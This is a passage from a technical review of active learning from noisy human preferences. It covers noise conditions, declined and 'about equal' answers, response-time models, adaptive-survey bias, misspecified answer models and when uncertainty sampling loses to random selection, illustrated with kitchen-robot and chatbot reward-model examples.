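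How many questions this saves depends on η, the share of answers that even the best limit gets wrong, and ε, the extra error allowed. If η is below ε/16, the number of questions grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/ε, as in binary search, but for an ε of 1% this condition allows only about one wrong answer in 1,600. If η is larger than ε, the number of questions grows as η²/ε². For an ε of 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms, that means 100 questions if 10% of the answers are wrong and 900 if 30% are, compared with 10,000 from the same kind of bound for random selection. No active method can improve on η²/ε² by more than a constant factor, and A² never needs many more answers than random selection.

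Balcan and colleagues make no assumption about why the answers are wrong, so they guarantee only that A² finds the rule that best predicts the answers people give. If the owner always underestimates the robot's speed, A² will learn a limit that is too high.

*Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (Raj and Bach, 2021) proves a weaker guarantee for uncertainty sampling. In the version it studies, the program is less likely to ask about a case when its prediction is more confident. The paper bounds the error rate by the sum of a term proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of cases the program has seen, and a term proportional to the amount of noise. The second term does not shrink as the program sees more cases, so the guarantee allows a permanent error but does not prove that there is one.

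### The price of repetition

The most direct remedy is to ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, gives a number of answers that is always enough. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with at least 95% confidence after

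n = ln(20) / (2(p − ½)²)

answers. The bound is cautious, so the last column of the table gives the number that is enough according to the exact probabilities.

| Advantage in value | Chance that one answer is right | Answers by Hoeffding's bound | Answers actually needed for a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 2,400 | about 1,080 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 100 | about 45 |
| 1 | 73% | 29 | 11 |
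| 2 | 88% | 11 | 3 |

Near a tie, halving the advantage quadruples the number of answers. At ten seconds each, 1,080 answers would take three hours.

Repetition takes far fewer answers if people make mistakes at the same rate on every question, for instance because they sometimes press the wrong button. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) describes it as an established remedy for that kind of noise. Suppose the robot's owner gives a wrong answer 12% of the time, however close the speed is to the limit. A search with seven questions then has a 41% chance of getting seven right answers. If the robot collects 49 answers by asking each question seven times, and takes the majority answer to each, the chance rises to 96%.

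These calculations assume that each answer is independent. An owner who remembers the question will probably repeat the earlier answer, right or wrong. Shuffling the options, as in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study, addresses only this memory problem. If someone cannot see which of two robot arms is moving faster, or misunderstands what "fast" will do to the plates, the cause of the error remains when the question is repeated, and asking 49 times would produce the same mistake 49 times.

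Asking different people avoids their individual quirks but not the mistakes they share, such as a tendency to prefer longer chatbot responses. If any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, then n answers are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of just 0.1, 2,400 answers are worth about 10. Zhao and Jun's guarantee for settling near-ties also depends on independent answers, so it fails in the same circumstances.

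### How errors rise near a boundary

Active selection helps more if answers stay fairly reliable close to the boundary. Learning theorists distinguish two conditions on this reliability, named after the mathematicians Pascal Massart and Alexandre Tsybakov.

Under the Massart condition, the error rate stays below some fixed level under 50%, such as 40%, even right beside the boundary. Under the Tsybakov condition, it may approach 50% at the boundary, but only at a limited speed. In Yan and colleagues' version, the chance of a wrong answer at distance Δ from the boundary is at most

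½(1 − CΔ^β),

where C is a constant and β describes how quickly answers become unreliable. The Massart condition is the special case in which β is 0.

The phone plans that differ only by a dollar a month are close to the Massart case, since people make few errors even when the price difference is tiny. The kitchen robot's speeds follow the Tsybakov condition with a β of 1. Near a tie, the logistic model's error rate is about ½ − V/4, where V is the advantage, so accuracy above chance shrinks in proportion to V.

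The standard rates come from Castro and Nowak's *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* (2008). If the program chooses its questions, locating a threshold to within a fraction ε of the range takes about ε^(−2β) questions. If it draws them at random, only about a fraction ε of them land that close to the threshold, so it needs 1/ε times as many, or ε^(−(2β+1)). The table gives the numbers for a precision of 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

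| Condition | Chosen questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (Massart) | about 7 | 100 |
| β = 1 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| β = 2 | 100 million | 10 billion |

When answers are unreliable near the threshold, choosing the questions still reduces the number needed by a large factor, but the learner needs more than the logarithmic number that binary search would take. If a program has only the information that its owner's answers follow a logistic model, seven questions probably won't be enough to determine a speed limit.

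Locating the threshold precisely may matter less than it seems from these numbers, because a small error in its position affects only cases that are hard to tell apart anyway. Castro and Nowak therefore also measure how much more often the learned threshold gives wrong answers than the true one does. When β is 1, this extra error falls as 1/n with chosen questions and as n^(−2/3) with random ones. After 1,000 questions, again ignoring constants, it is 0.1% with chosen questions and 1% with random ones. As β grows, both rates approach n^(−1/2), so the advantage of choosing questions shrinks.

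With more than one feature, the program has to locate a whole boundary instead of a single point. Yan and colleagues search for a threshold along many parallel lines and join the results with a smooth surface. With three features, a fairly smooth boundary and a precision of 1%, this takes around 100 searches.

Both conditions fail in strange cases, because the owner may be guessing or confidently wrong about a way of carrying plates that is far from the boundary between good and bad.

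### Letting people decline

If people decline more often as they get closer to a boundary, a program can locate it better from the questions they decline than from the answers they give. Yan and colleagues compare two people who, at distance Δ from the threshold, each give a correct answer with probability Δ and no useful answer the rest of the time. In those remaining cases, one says "I don't know" and the other answers by tossing a coin. To reach a precision of 1%, the program needs about 100 questions for the first person and 10,000 for the second, ignoring constants and logarithms.

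The difference arises because one correct answer from the first person is enough, and at a distance of 0.01 the program needs about 100 questions to get one. A correct answer from the second person looks the same as a coin toss, so the program has to detect a 1% signal among random answers. That takes on the order of 100², or 10,000, answers.

Their algorithm can use declined questions even when the answers themselves are unreliable:

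1. It asks repeatedly about the points one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way along the remaining range.
2. If the person declines significantly more often at the midpoint than at the quarter point, the threshold must be closer to the midpoint. The algorithm then discards the part of the range below the quarter point. It makes the same comparison at the other end.
3. It also counts the answers at the quarter and three-quarter points. If these become significant first, it uses them instead.
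4. It repeats the process with the remaining three quarters of the range.

Suppose the person declines a question at distance Δ from the threshold with probability 1 − Δ^α, and the error rate among the remaining answers follows the Tsybakov condition with exponent β. Locating the threshold to precision ε takes about ε^(−α−2β) questions using the answers, but about ε^(−α) using the declined questions. If α and β are both 1 and the precision is 1%, the answers require about a million questions and the declined questions about 100. The algorithm does not need to know α or β in advance.

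This improvement requires the rate of declining to keep rising all the way to the boundary. Specifically, whenever the distance to the boundary shrinks by a third, the share of questions the person answers must fall by at least some fixed fraction, so the person declines nearly every question right at the boundary. Yan and colleagues give a counterexample in which someone declines 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The declined questions then give no information about where the boundary lies in that range, and the program must rely on the answers.

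### An "about equal" option

For comparisons, the natural way to decline is to answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues extended the logistic model to allow for this in their robot simulations. They introduced a number δ for the smallest difference that the person can perceive. With V(A) and V(B) for the values of the options, the probabilities are

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − (V(A) − V(B))))

P("about equal") = (e^(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B),

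where P(B) has the same form as P(A) with the options swapped. If δ is 0, nobody ever answers "about equal" and the formula becomes the ordinary logistic model. The simulations used a δ of 1, which gives these probabilities:

| Advantage in value | Chooses the better option | Chooses the worse option | "About equal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29% | 25% | 46% |
| 1 | 50% | 12% | 38% |
| 2 | 73% | 5% | 22% |
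| 4 | 95% | 1% | 4% |

With an advantage of 2, allowing the answer "about equal" reduces the share of wrong answers from 12% to 5%. But "about equal" does not meet Yan and colleagues' condition, because its probability rises only from 46.1% to 46.2% as the advantage falls from 0.1 to 0. A program can use these answers to get near a tie, but from there it has to rely on definite choices.

An answer of "about equal" can also give the program information that a forced choice cannot. In the earlier choice between the quick path and the safe one, three weights on safety were equally likely, and the middle weight makes the two paths nearly tied. If the owner has to pick a path, the probability of the middle weight stays at about a third, whichever path they pick. An answer of "about equal" raises it to 59%, because owners with the other two weights would seldom say that.

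The value of δ will differ between people, since some notice small differences and others say "about equal" whenever a question looks tedious. Bıyık and colleagues show how the program can learn each person's δ along with their values.

A more serious problem is that people may choose "about equal" for different reasons. An owner who has never seen plates slide across the floor under a cloth may choose it because they don't know what would happen. The formula counts this answer as evidence that the two methods are similar in value, even though one of them may break every plate. Offering "these are about equal" and "I can't judge this" as separate answers would prevent the mistake, if people used them as intended.

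A program can discard the questions that people decline to judge, as Hejna and Sadigh's robot program did with skipped questions. This keeps guesses out of the training data, but it also loses information, since a record of skipped questions can help the program predict which ones to avoid.

### People who cannot answer yet

Sometimes a person cannot answer because they have not decided what the question means. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone sorting web pages by whether they are about basketball. The work is easy until a page about basketball jerseys turns up. The person first says "I don't know" to such pages, then settles on a rule and applies it to all of them. Huang and colleagues call the moment of decision an epiphany. The same pattern had appeared in earlier experiments in which people sorted pages about cooking,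 gardening and travel.

In their model, the person can answer questions about familiar topics but declines all questions about an unfamiliar one. Each new question about the unfamiliar topic has a fixed chance of producing the epiphany. If that chance is 5%, the program has to ask 20 such questions on average. With several unfamiliar topics, the number of extra questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of topics. The questions must be different, because otherwise the program could bring about an epiphany just by repeating one. It therefore helps to ask about similar cases, but not to repeat a question.

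Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on where the unfamiliar topic lies. Huang and colleagues simulated a search for a threshold at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the person could not at first judge anything between 0.4 and 0.6, the number of extra questions grew almost in proportion to the expected wait. When the unfamiliar stretch was between 0.7 and 0.9, the wait made no difference, because the program soon ruled that stretch out and stopped asking about it.

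They found the same contrast in a simulation with handwritten digits, where the program had to separate 5s from all other digits. If the simulated person could not at first judge 1s, which look very different from 5s, active learning always needed far fewer labels than passive learning. If the person could not at first judge 3s, which look similar to 5s, and epiphanies were rare, active learning needed as many labels as passive learning. When epiphanies were rarest, neither method reached a 4% error rate within 13,000 queries.

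In the model, an epiphany is permanent and always leads to the correct rule, which is an optimistic assumption about people. The participants who changed their minds about kidney allocation show that a decision may not last. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may come to doubt their earlier labels. They also suggest bringing about an epiphany with less effort by showing the person a screenful of examples without asking for labels.

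### Response times

People also reveal hesitation by how long they take, without having to press another button. In Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study, slower answers were more likely to change later. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model from psychology. Evidence builds up in the person's mind until it is strong enough for one option, and then the person answers. On average the evidence drifts towards the better option, at a speed equal to the advantage V, but random noise pushes it both ways. If the person answers when the evidence reaches a for one option or −a for the other, then

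P(the person chooses the better option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2aV))

average decision time = (a/V) × tanh(aV),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. A larger a describes a more cautious person, who is slower and makes fewer mistakes. With an a of ½, the first formula is the ordinary logistic model. The table shows what the second adds. The last two columns give the Fisher information about V from one answer.

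| Advantage in value | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time compared with an exact tie | Information from the choice | Information from the choice and the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 99.9% | 0.249 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 88% | 76% | 0.105 | 0.190 |
| 4 | 98% | 48% | 0.018 | 0.120 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 25% | 0.0003 | 0.062 |

Response times therefore help most on easy questions. With an advantage of 4 or 8, the person almost always makes the same choice, so the choice barely distinguishes a strong preference from a very strong one. But the answer comes twice as fast when the advantage is 8 as when it is 4. At a near-tie, the time adds almost nothing, because a slow answer suggests that the options are close in value but doesn't show which one is better.

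Recording response times weakens the case for asking about near-ties. In the drift-diffusion model, a second of deliberation is equally informative on easy and hard questions, as long as the program records the time. In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested programs that had to find a person's favourite option within a fixed amount of that person's time. They simulated the people, setting each one's values and caution from three datasets of real choices and response times. Of the three main versions, the program that used response times made the fewest errors, and the one that used only choices and concentrated on weak preferences made the most. The latter had to guess which preferences were weak, and those questions took longer to answer.

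Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extend the idea to programs that do not choose their questions. They show that as people's preferences get stronger, the error in the learned values grows exponentially if the program uses only choices, but only polynomially if it also uses response times. They also designed a training method in which small mistakes in predicting response times barely affect the learned values. It did better than the choice-only method on about 500,000 image comparisons, but a formula generated both the choices and the times, so the test shows only that the method works if people follow the drift-diffusion model.

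Response times can also help when a program learns from many people who want different things. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A by 1 unit and 30% prefer response B by 4. B is better by half a unit on average, but people choose A 51.7% of the time. The people who prefer B take only about half as long to answer as they would at a tie, so their response times give evidence of a strong preference that a count of choices misses. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) gives a method for recovering the average preference from anonymous answers and their times. The method assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before answering, so an impatient person would look like one with strong preferences. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model cannot always adapt to a new person's values from choices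 alone, and that adding response times solves the problem.

Real response times also depend on reading speed, text length and interruptions. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) accounts for some of this by comparing times only within groups, such as answers from the same person. The method ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the model to give the faster ones larger differences in value. It uses only the order of the times, so one very long pause has little effect. On artificial data with simulated times, it needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons to match a model trained only on choices. The test on language models used agreement between annotators instead of response times, so it does not show how well times work for long texts.

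Li and colleagues warn that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourcing, where people's attention varies, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out distracted answers. Even an attentive person's speed can mislead the program on a strange case. Someone who is sure that the plates will stay on the robot's forearm may answer at once, and the program will interpret the quick answer as a strong preference.

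## Do wrong answers to chosen questions slow learning or bias it?

Wrong answers slow learning but don't bias it if the program's answer model correctly predicts how often people give them and the program uses every answer it has collected. If either condition fails, the program can settle on a false conclusion, and choosing the questions can make this more likely. Survey researchers argued about this problem in the 2000s, when marketing software already adapted its questions to each respondent.

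### A winner's curse in balanced questions

Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, studied a popular kind of survey in which people compare two products and give a number for how much they prefer one. The software used each person's earlier answers to pick two products that should appeal to that person about equally. Hauser and Toubia found that this inflated the estimates of all preferences, minor ones by a larger percentage than major ones.

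An example with two features shows why. Suppose a laptop bag's handle is worth 15 points to a shopper and its inside pocket is worth 20. The most balanced question compares a bag with only the pocket to a bag with only the handle, and the correct answer is that the pocket is better by 5. But the shopper's answer is off by 10, with equal chances of being too high or too low. The program then asks about whichever feature now looks less valuable, because the most balanced question left compares a bag with only that feature to a bag with neither. To keep the example simple, suppose the shopper answers this question correctly.

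| Shopper's first answer | Next question is about | Estimate for the handle | Estimate for the pocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket better by 15 | Handle | 15 | 30 |
| Handle better by 5 | Pocket | 25 | 20 |
| Average of the two cases | | 20 | 25 |
| True value | | 15 | 20 |

Both estimates are 5 points too high on average, an overestimate of 33% for the handle and 25% for the pocket. This happens because the program always checks the feature that the error made look worse. If it had asked about the handle every time, its estimates for the pocket would have been 30 and 10, which average to the correct 20.

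Hauser and Toubia call this a winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. The question the program chooses looks balanced partly because of earlier errors, so the true answer tends to be further from zero than the program predicted.

Hauser and Toubia also simulated 1,000 respondents who each answered 20 questions about ten features. The estimates were 18% too high for the two least important features and 11% to 12% too high for most of the others. Price was one of the two least important, and because the survey used it to convert the other preferences into money, it undervalued most of the other features. A feature worth $150 to respondents appeared to be worth $142, so a company that could add it for $145 would wrongly have left it out. The bias disappeared when they kept the same questions but drew new random errors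 for the answers, which is good evidence that it came from the link between each question and the errors in earlier answers.

In data from a real survey about laptop bags, Hauser and Toubia found that response error was 16% larger for the 80 people who answered adaptive questions than for the 88 who answered fixed ones. This is only one survey, but it does not support the hope some researchers had that difficult, balanced questions would make people think harder and answer more accurately.

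Hauser and Toubia describe the effects as modest and easy to avoid. They also tried an adaptive method in which simulated people chose a product without saying how much they preferred it, and found no significant bias compared with fixed questions. Their result is therefore a weaker objection to the "which do you prefer?" queries that robots and chatbots use.

### Why a Bayesian learner can ignore how it chose the questions

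Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, replied that a Bayesian analysis of all the data can ignore the way in which the program chose its questions. Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, extend the argument to surveys and recommender systems in which people make choices. If w stands for the person's values, q for a question and a for an answer, the probability of a whole interview is

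P(a₁ | q₁, w) × Q(q₂ | q₁, a₁) × P(a₂ | q₂, w) × Q(q₃ | q₁, a₁, q₂, a₂) × …

The P terms come from the answer model. The Q terms are the probabilities that the program asks each question, given everything that came before. They don't contain w, because the program has no access to the person's values and chooses questions using only the earlier answers. Each Q therefore multiplies the probability of every hypothesis by the same number, which cancels when Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities.

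Suppose the robot's owner is one of two kinds, one who would choose the quick movement 88% of the time and one who would choose it 12% of the time. The owner chooses it, and the robot then has a 70% chance of asking about vases next. If it does, the two hypotheses have weights of 0.88 × 0.7 and 0.12 × 0.7, which rescale to 88% and 12%, the same as without the 70%. Both kinds of owner would have the same chance of getting the vase question after giving that answer, so getting it reveals nothing further about the owner.

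This is compatible with the laptop bag example, where the program used both answers and its estimates were still too high, because the two arguments average over different things. Hauser and Toubia take one shopper with fixed values and average over all the answers that shopper might give. A Bayesian program takes one set of answers and averages over all the shoppers who might have given them. If its starting belief and answer model are correct, it will be wrong in 5% of the cases in which it is 95% sure, whichever rule chose the questions. The laptop bag estimates also don't use a starting belief, which would have treated an unusually high value as unlikely. Danaf and colleagues add that estimates like these can be biased in a short survey and still approach the truth as data accumulate.

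The reply holds only if the program keeps all the data. Suppose the robot uses the owner's first answer to choose the next question and then deletes that answer. Of the owners who chose the quick movement and so get the question reserved for them, 88% care mostly about speed, but the robot would go back to assuming a 50% chance. Danaf and colleagues point out that Hauser and Toubia's simulation left out data in a similar way. The software first asked people to rate the importance of each feature and used the ratings to select its questions, but the final analysis omitted them. That may account for some of the bias in the simulation, though not for the bias in the two-feature example.

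Zhao and Jun's algorithm needs new answers for its final fit because its guarantee cannot rely on a correct starting belief.

### What happens when the answer model is wrong

The robot's conclusion depends on the probabilities in its answer model, so if those are wrong, the conclusion is too. Suppose the robot is considering two equally likely hypotheses about its owner and can ask one of two questions. Its answer model gives the owner a 95% chance of answering a strange question correctly and an 85% chance for an ordinary one. The expected information gain is 0.71 bits for the strange question and 0.39 bits for the ordinary one, so the robot asks the strange one. But the owner doesn't know the answer and picks one at random. The robot is now 95% sure of a hypothesis that has only a 50% chance of being right. If it had asked the ordinary question, it would have been 85% sure and right 85%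 of the time.

Asking more of these strange questions would not help. The robot's model scores every strange question above an ordinary one, however sure the robot already is, so the robot keeps asking them until it runs out of new ones. After nine random answers, it always assigns at least 95% probability to one hypothesis, and about half the time it assigns more than 99.9%. The hypothesis it favours still has only a 50% chance of being right.

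*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) gives a general reason why a wrong answer model can favour questions that look highly informative but turn out not to be. Information gain depends on the model both for predicting the answer and for updating the belief afterwards. The paper's method treats the choice of question as a game against an opponent who may alter the model within set limits, and picks the question with the highest information gain in the worst case.

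This problem affects random selection much less. If one question in 100 is strange, a program that picks questions at random will ask a strange one 1% of the time, while a program that maximizes information gain will ask it first.

The same thing happens when the model's mistakes are small and cancel out on average. Suppose a pool has 100 questions, all of which people answer correctly 85% of the time, and the program's estimates of that rate are off by about 5 percentage points in either direction. The highest estimate will typically be around 97.5%. The program picks that question, which should provide 0.83 bits of information according to the estimate but actually provides 0.39. This is another winner's curse, because ranking many questions by their estimated value favours those whose reliability the model most overestimates.

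A program can guard against wrong answers by treating their reliability as uncertain. If the robot assigned equal probability to the owner being 95% reliable on the strange question and to the owner guessing, the expected gain from one answer would fall from 0.71 to 0.15 bits, and the robot would ask the ordinary question.

An answer model can also wrongly assume that everyone has the same values. Hauser and Toubia simulated people whose values varied and fitted a single set of weights to all their answers. The average estimates were 41% too low. The program asks each person about the feature they seem to value less, so most of its direct answers about a feature come from people who care little for it. If the handle and the pocket are each worth anything from 0 to 40 points, with an average of 20, and the second question asks about whichever the person values less, the average answer to it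 will be 13.3, even if nobody makes a mistake.

### Fitting the wrong shape

The model may also be wrong about how value depends on the features. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, start from a case where the true relationship is a curve but the program can learn only a straight line.

For example, suppose the owner's annoyance at the robot equals the square of its speed, for speeds from 0 to 1 metre per second, but the robot assumes that annoyance is proportional to speed. The robot chooses the speeds at which it asks the owner to rate the annoyance. Under its model, the fastest movement gives the clearest signal about the proportion, so it asks only about 1 metre per second. The owner's ratings average 1, and the robot concludes that annoyance equals speed. At half a metre per second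 it predicts 0.5, but the true value is 0.25. Questions spread evenly over all speeds would have led it to a proportion of 0.75, which is still wrong but lowers the average squared error across all speeds from 0.033 to 0.0125. Extra questions at top speed, however many, would not produce this improvement.

After running simulations of this kind, Sloman and colleagues studied preferences by having simulated people accept or refuse gambles from a set of 200, such as an even chance of winning or losing $10. When the simulated people followed the theory of choice that the program assumed, selecting gambles by information gain led to faster learning than selecting them at random. When they followed prospect theory, which describes real choices better, information gain led to worse predictions than random selection, and the difference persisted through 100 questions.

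The harm was smaller when the program was set to treat people as less consistent than they really are. Assuming more noise makes the program give less weight to each answer, so it is slower to rule out hypotheses that its model cannot evaluate properly. Sloman and colleagues acknowledge that the program also learns less from good answers.

*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) splits the prediction error into parts. In the annoyance example, 0.0125 of the error comes from the straight line itself, and the remaining 0.021 comes from asking only at top speed. With more complicated models, the two kinds of error also interact, since errors from the choice of questions can add to the model's own errors or offset them. Tang and colleagues designed a rule that selects questions by how informative and typical they are and by whether their answers are likely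 to offset the model's error. In their experiments, it did better than rules based on informativeness alone, typicality alone, or the two together.

### More wrong answers, or wrong answers in worse places?

A program that asks about hard cases may do badly because it collects more wrong answers than random selection would, or because wrong answers near a boundary do more damage than the same number spread around at random. Asking again can reduce the number of errors, but if their location is the problem, the selection rule has to change.

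In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) tried to separate these explanations using three public datasets: 569 breast tumours, 1,372 banknotes and 19,020 telescope signals. In each, a program learned to sort cases into two classes. It began with 20 correct labels and collected 100 more, either by uncertainty sampling or at random. Uy repeated every comparison with 100 random seeds, each of which gave both methods the same starting data.

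With perfect labels, uncertainty sampling did better on all three datasets, by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points of accuracy, weighting both classes equally and averaging over the learning curve. Uy then corrupted up to 30% of the labels in two ways. In one, every label was equally likely to be wrong. In the other, the average error rate was the same, but errors were more common near the boundary between the classes.

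The results were mixed:

- On the tumour data, errors concentrated near the boundary reduced the advantage of uncertainty sampling more than evenly spread errors did, at six of the eight noise rates. The difference at those rates was 0.8 to 1.3 points. There was no reliable difference on the other two datasets.
- Uy also ran uncertainty sampling with evenly spread errors, at a rate that gave it about the same share of wrong labels as it had collected under boundary noise. There was no reliable sign that errors near the boundary did more harm. On the telescope data they did less harm at two noise rates, by 1.4 and 1.9 points.
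- The average advantage of uncertainty sampling over random selection never fell below zero at any noise rate.

This suggests that uncertainty sampling can tolerate a fair number of wrong answers, and it counts against the idea that errors near a boundary are always the worst kind. But the noise was simulated and fairly mild. No label had more than a 45% chance of being wrong, so even the hardest cases carried some information, as under the Massart condition. Each error was also independent of the others. Uy's simulation leaves out how real people guess at exact ties, share misconceptions and can be confidently wrong about strange cases.

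Whether uncertainty sampling helped also depended on the measure. On the telescope data with perfect labels, it raised final accuracy by 1.1 points but made the program worse at ranking cases by how likely they were to be real signals. With false alarms allowed on 10% of background events, the program caught 9 percentage points fewer of the real signals than one trained on random cases.

### Simulated moral preferences

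In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested several violations of the usual assumptions, using choices like those in the kidney studies. They simulated people who each made up to 50 comparisons between patients with 3 to 15 features. They chose the comparisons by information gain, by closeness to the current model's boundary (a form of uncertainty sampling) or at random. They then used the model to predict each person's choices in 1,000 new comparisons.

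In one set of simulations, people's values changed partway through. Some people dropped all but one feature, some began to consider more features, and others switched to unrelated values. With five features, information gain often recovered well. When people narrowed to their most important feature after ten comparisons, information gain overtook random selection within another ten. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active methods often did no better than random selection for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse. All three methods were learning from outdated answers, but the active ones had also used those answers to choose questions.

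In another set, the program wrongly assumed that people add up weighted features. Some instead used if-then rules, such as giving priority to anyone over 50. Others let one feature change the importance of another, or considered information the program did not have. Active selection still helped when the mismatch was small. As the mismatch grew, its advantage over random selection shrank or disappeared, and with if-then rules and few features, active selection was sometimes slightly worse.

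The simulations of noise are the most relevant to near-ties. Keswani and colleagues compared two kinds:

- **Response noise** is a random amount that the simulated person adds after working out the difference in value. It has the same typical size for every question, so it mostly reverses answers to near-ties.
- **Preference noise** changes the weights themselves. The person draws slightly different weights for each question and then answers consistently with them.

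Information gain still beat random selection under heavy response noise, and in one test it was ahead after as few as 20 comparisons. The boundary method had an advantage only when the noise was mild. Active selection can therefore still help when errors are concentrated at near-ties, if the selection rule accounts for them. Under preference noise, neither active method was clearly better than random selection at almost every noise level.

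A likely reason is that preference noise grows with the differences between the options. The quick path saves 5 units of time but loses 4.9 of safety. If each weight varies by about 0.2 from one question to the next, the difference in value varies by about 1.4. The true advantage is only 0.1, so the owner picks the better path just 53% of the time. When two paths differ only by 0.1 in time, the difference in value varies by only 0.02, and the owner is almost always right. Under response noise, both questions would be equally hard. A program that assumes response noise will therefore choose questions with large, cancelling differences, where preference noise causes the most errors.

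Keswani and colleagues used simulated respondents and tested each problem separately. A real respondent may change their mind, use if-then rules and waver all in the same session.

### Losing to random selection with perfect answers

Active selection can be less accurate than random selection even when every label is correct. *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang, 2023) proves this for programs that ask about the cases closest to their current boundary, which is the same as uncertainty sampling for the models in the paper. This can happen when the number of features is much larger than the number of labels, even if the program uses the true boundary to choose its cases.

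Cases near the boundary barely differ in the feature that determines the answer but differ widely in irrelevant features. With few labels, the program can easily learn to predict answers from one of those chance differences instead. The relevant feature is easier to identify from cases far from the boundary.

The size of the effect follows roughly from their analysis. Suppose a program learns from 100 correctly labeled cases with 1,000 features, only one of which matters. The relevant feature has a standard deviation of 3, and the others each have a standard deviation of 1. If the cases are chosen at random, they lie about 2.4 units from the boundary on average, and the program misclassifies roughly 13% of new cases. If the program instead picks cases that lie only 0.3 units away on average, it misclassifies about 41%, which is not much better than guessing.

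Țifrea and colleagues found the same pattern in 15 real datasets with more than 100 features each. They first removed the cases that a simple classifier got wrong, so that the labels would be free of noise. Random selection often did better with few labels, while uncertainty sampling usually did better once there were enough. Using the true boundary to choose cases made the results worse, because it selected uninformative cases even more reliably. Removing the quarter or half of the cases nearest the true boundary helped, but that boundary is unknown in practice. Excluding the cases nearest the program's estimated boundary did not help.

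Uy's datasets had only 4 to 30 features and at least 20 labels, which may be why uncertainty sampling did well there. A household robot that learns three or four weights is in a similar position. A reward model for a chatbot may have thousands of features and only a few hundred comparisons, which is much closer to the conditions where uncertainty sampling fails. This may be why uncertainty sampling started slowly in Zhao and Jun's test on chatbot responses. But human error could also cause a slow start, so researchers who find that uncertainty sampling loses to random selection need to compare the two with clean labels before attributing the result to human error.

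## How can a question be made easier without losing its information?

A question becomes easier when one option has a clearer advantage, but the answer then becomes more predictable and carries less information. The Fisher information formula from earlier, p(1 − p)x², shows how much information is lost. If the options' difference x on some feature stays the same, only p(1 − p) changes, and it is largest when each answer has a 50% chance.

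Suppose the kitchen robot's owner gives time and safety each a weight of 1. A quick path saves 5 units of time. The robot makes the choice easier by keeping its arm further from the vase, so the path loses less safety. As before, the calculation treats the weight on safety as known.

| Safety lost by the quick path | Chance that the owner chooses it | Information about the weight on time | Share of the maximum | Questions that give as much as 100 at a tie |
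|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6.25 | 100% | 100 |
| 4.15 | 70% | 5.25 | 84% | 119 |
| 3.61 | 80% | 4.00 | 64% | 156 |
| 2.80 | 90% | 2.25 | 36% | 278 |

Making a question slightly easier loses little information. Going from 50% to 70% loses a sixth of it, while going to 90% loses almost two-thirds. The same tradeoff applies to adaptive school tests, which choose each item according to the pupil's earlier answers. In the simplest model of such tests, x is always 1, so a test that aims for 70% right answers instead of 50% needs 19% more items for the same precision. A designer might accept the longer test to keep pupils from getting discouraged.

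The extra questions are unnecessary if people answer easier ones consistently enough. Information is proportional to the square of their consistency, so a 9% gain in consistency would make up for moving from a tie to a question where one option is chosen 70% of the time. The gain would have to be 25% at 80%, and 67% at 90%. Overlapping attributes produced gains of this size in the Dutch health survey, but overlap makes options easier to compare without necessarily giving one of them a clearer advantage. Speed helps less, because in the drift-diffusion model people decide only 13% faster at 80% than at a tie.

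For a chatbot, the features are numbers inside a language model. Liu and colleagues list one version of LLaMA with 4,096 of them. A person reading two responses may not notice even a large difference in these numbers, so a program designed to ask easier questions needs some measure of what people can tell apart.

### Multiplying disagreement by difference

Mu and colleagues take that measure from the robot's own behaviour. Their method, S-EPOA, keeps ensemble disagreement but favours pairs of clips that should differ in quality:

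1. Before anyone answers a question, a simulated robot practises without a goal and learns a range of distinct behaviours, called skills.
2. A separate network estimates how much total reward each skill would earn under the current reward model.
3. The program draws random pairs of clips, each produced by a known skill, and gives each pair the score (1 + D) × (1 + U). D is the difference between the two skills' estimated rewards, and U is the variance of the predicted choice across the copies of the model. The program rescales both to run from 0 to 1.
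4. It asks about the pair with the highest score, updates the reward model and repeats.

A pair with the most disagreement (U = 1) and no difference in reward (D = 0) scores 2. A pair with half as much disagreement and a difference of 0.8 scores 2.7, so the program ranks it higher. But a pair with the largest difference and no disagreement also scores 2, although every copy of the model already predicts the same answer. The rule favours pairs with both fairly high disagreement and a fairly large difference in reward. Early in training, the estimates of D may be wrong because they come from a reward model trained on few answers.

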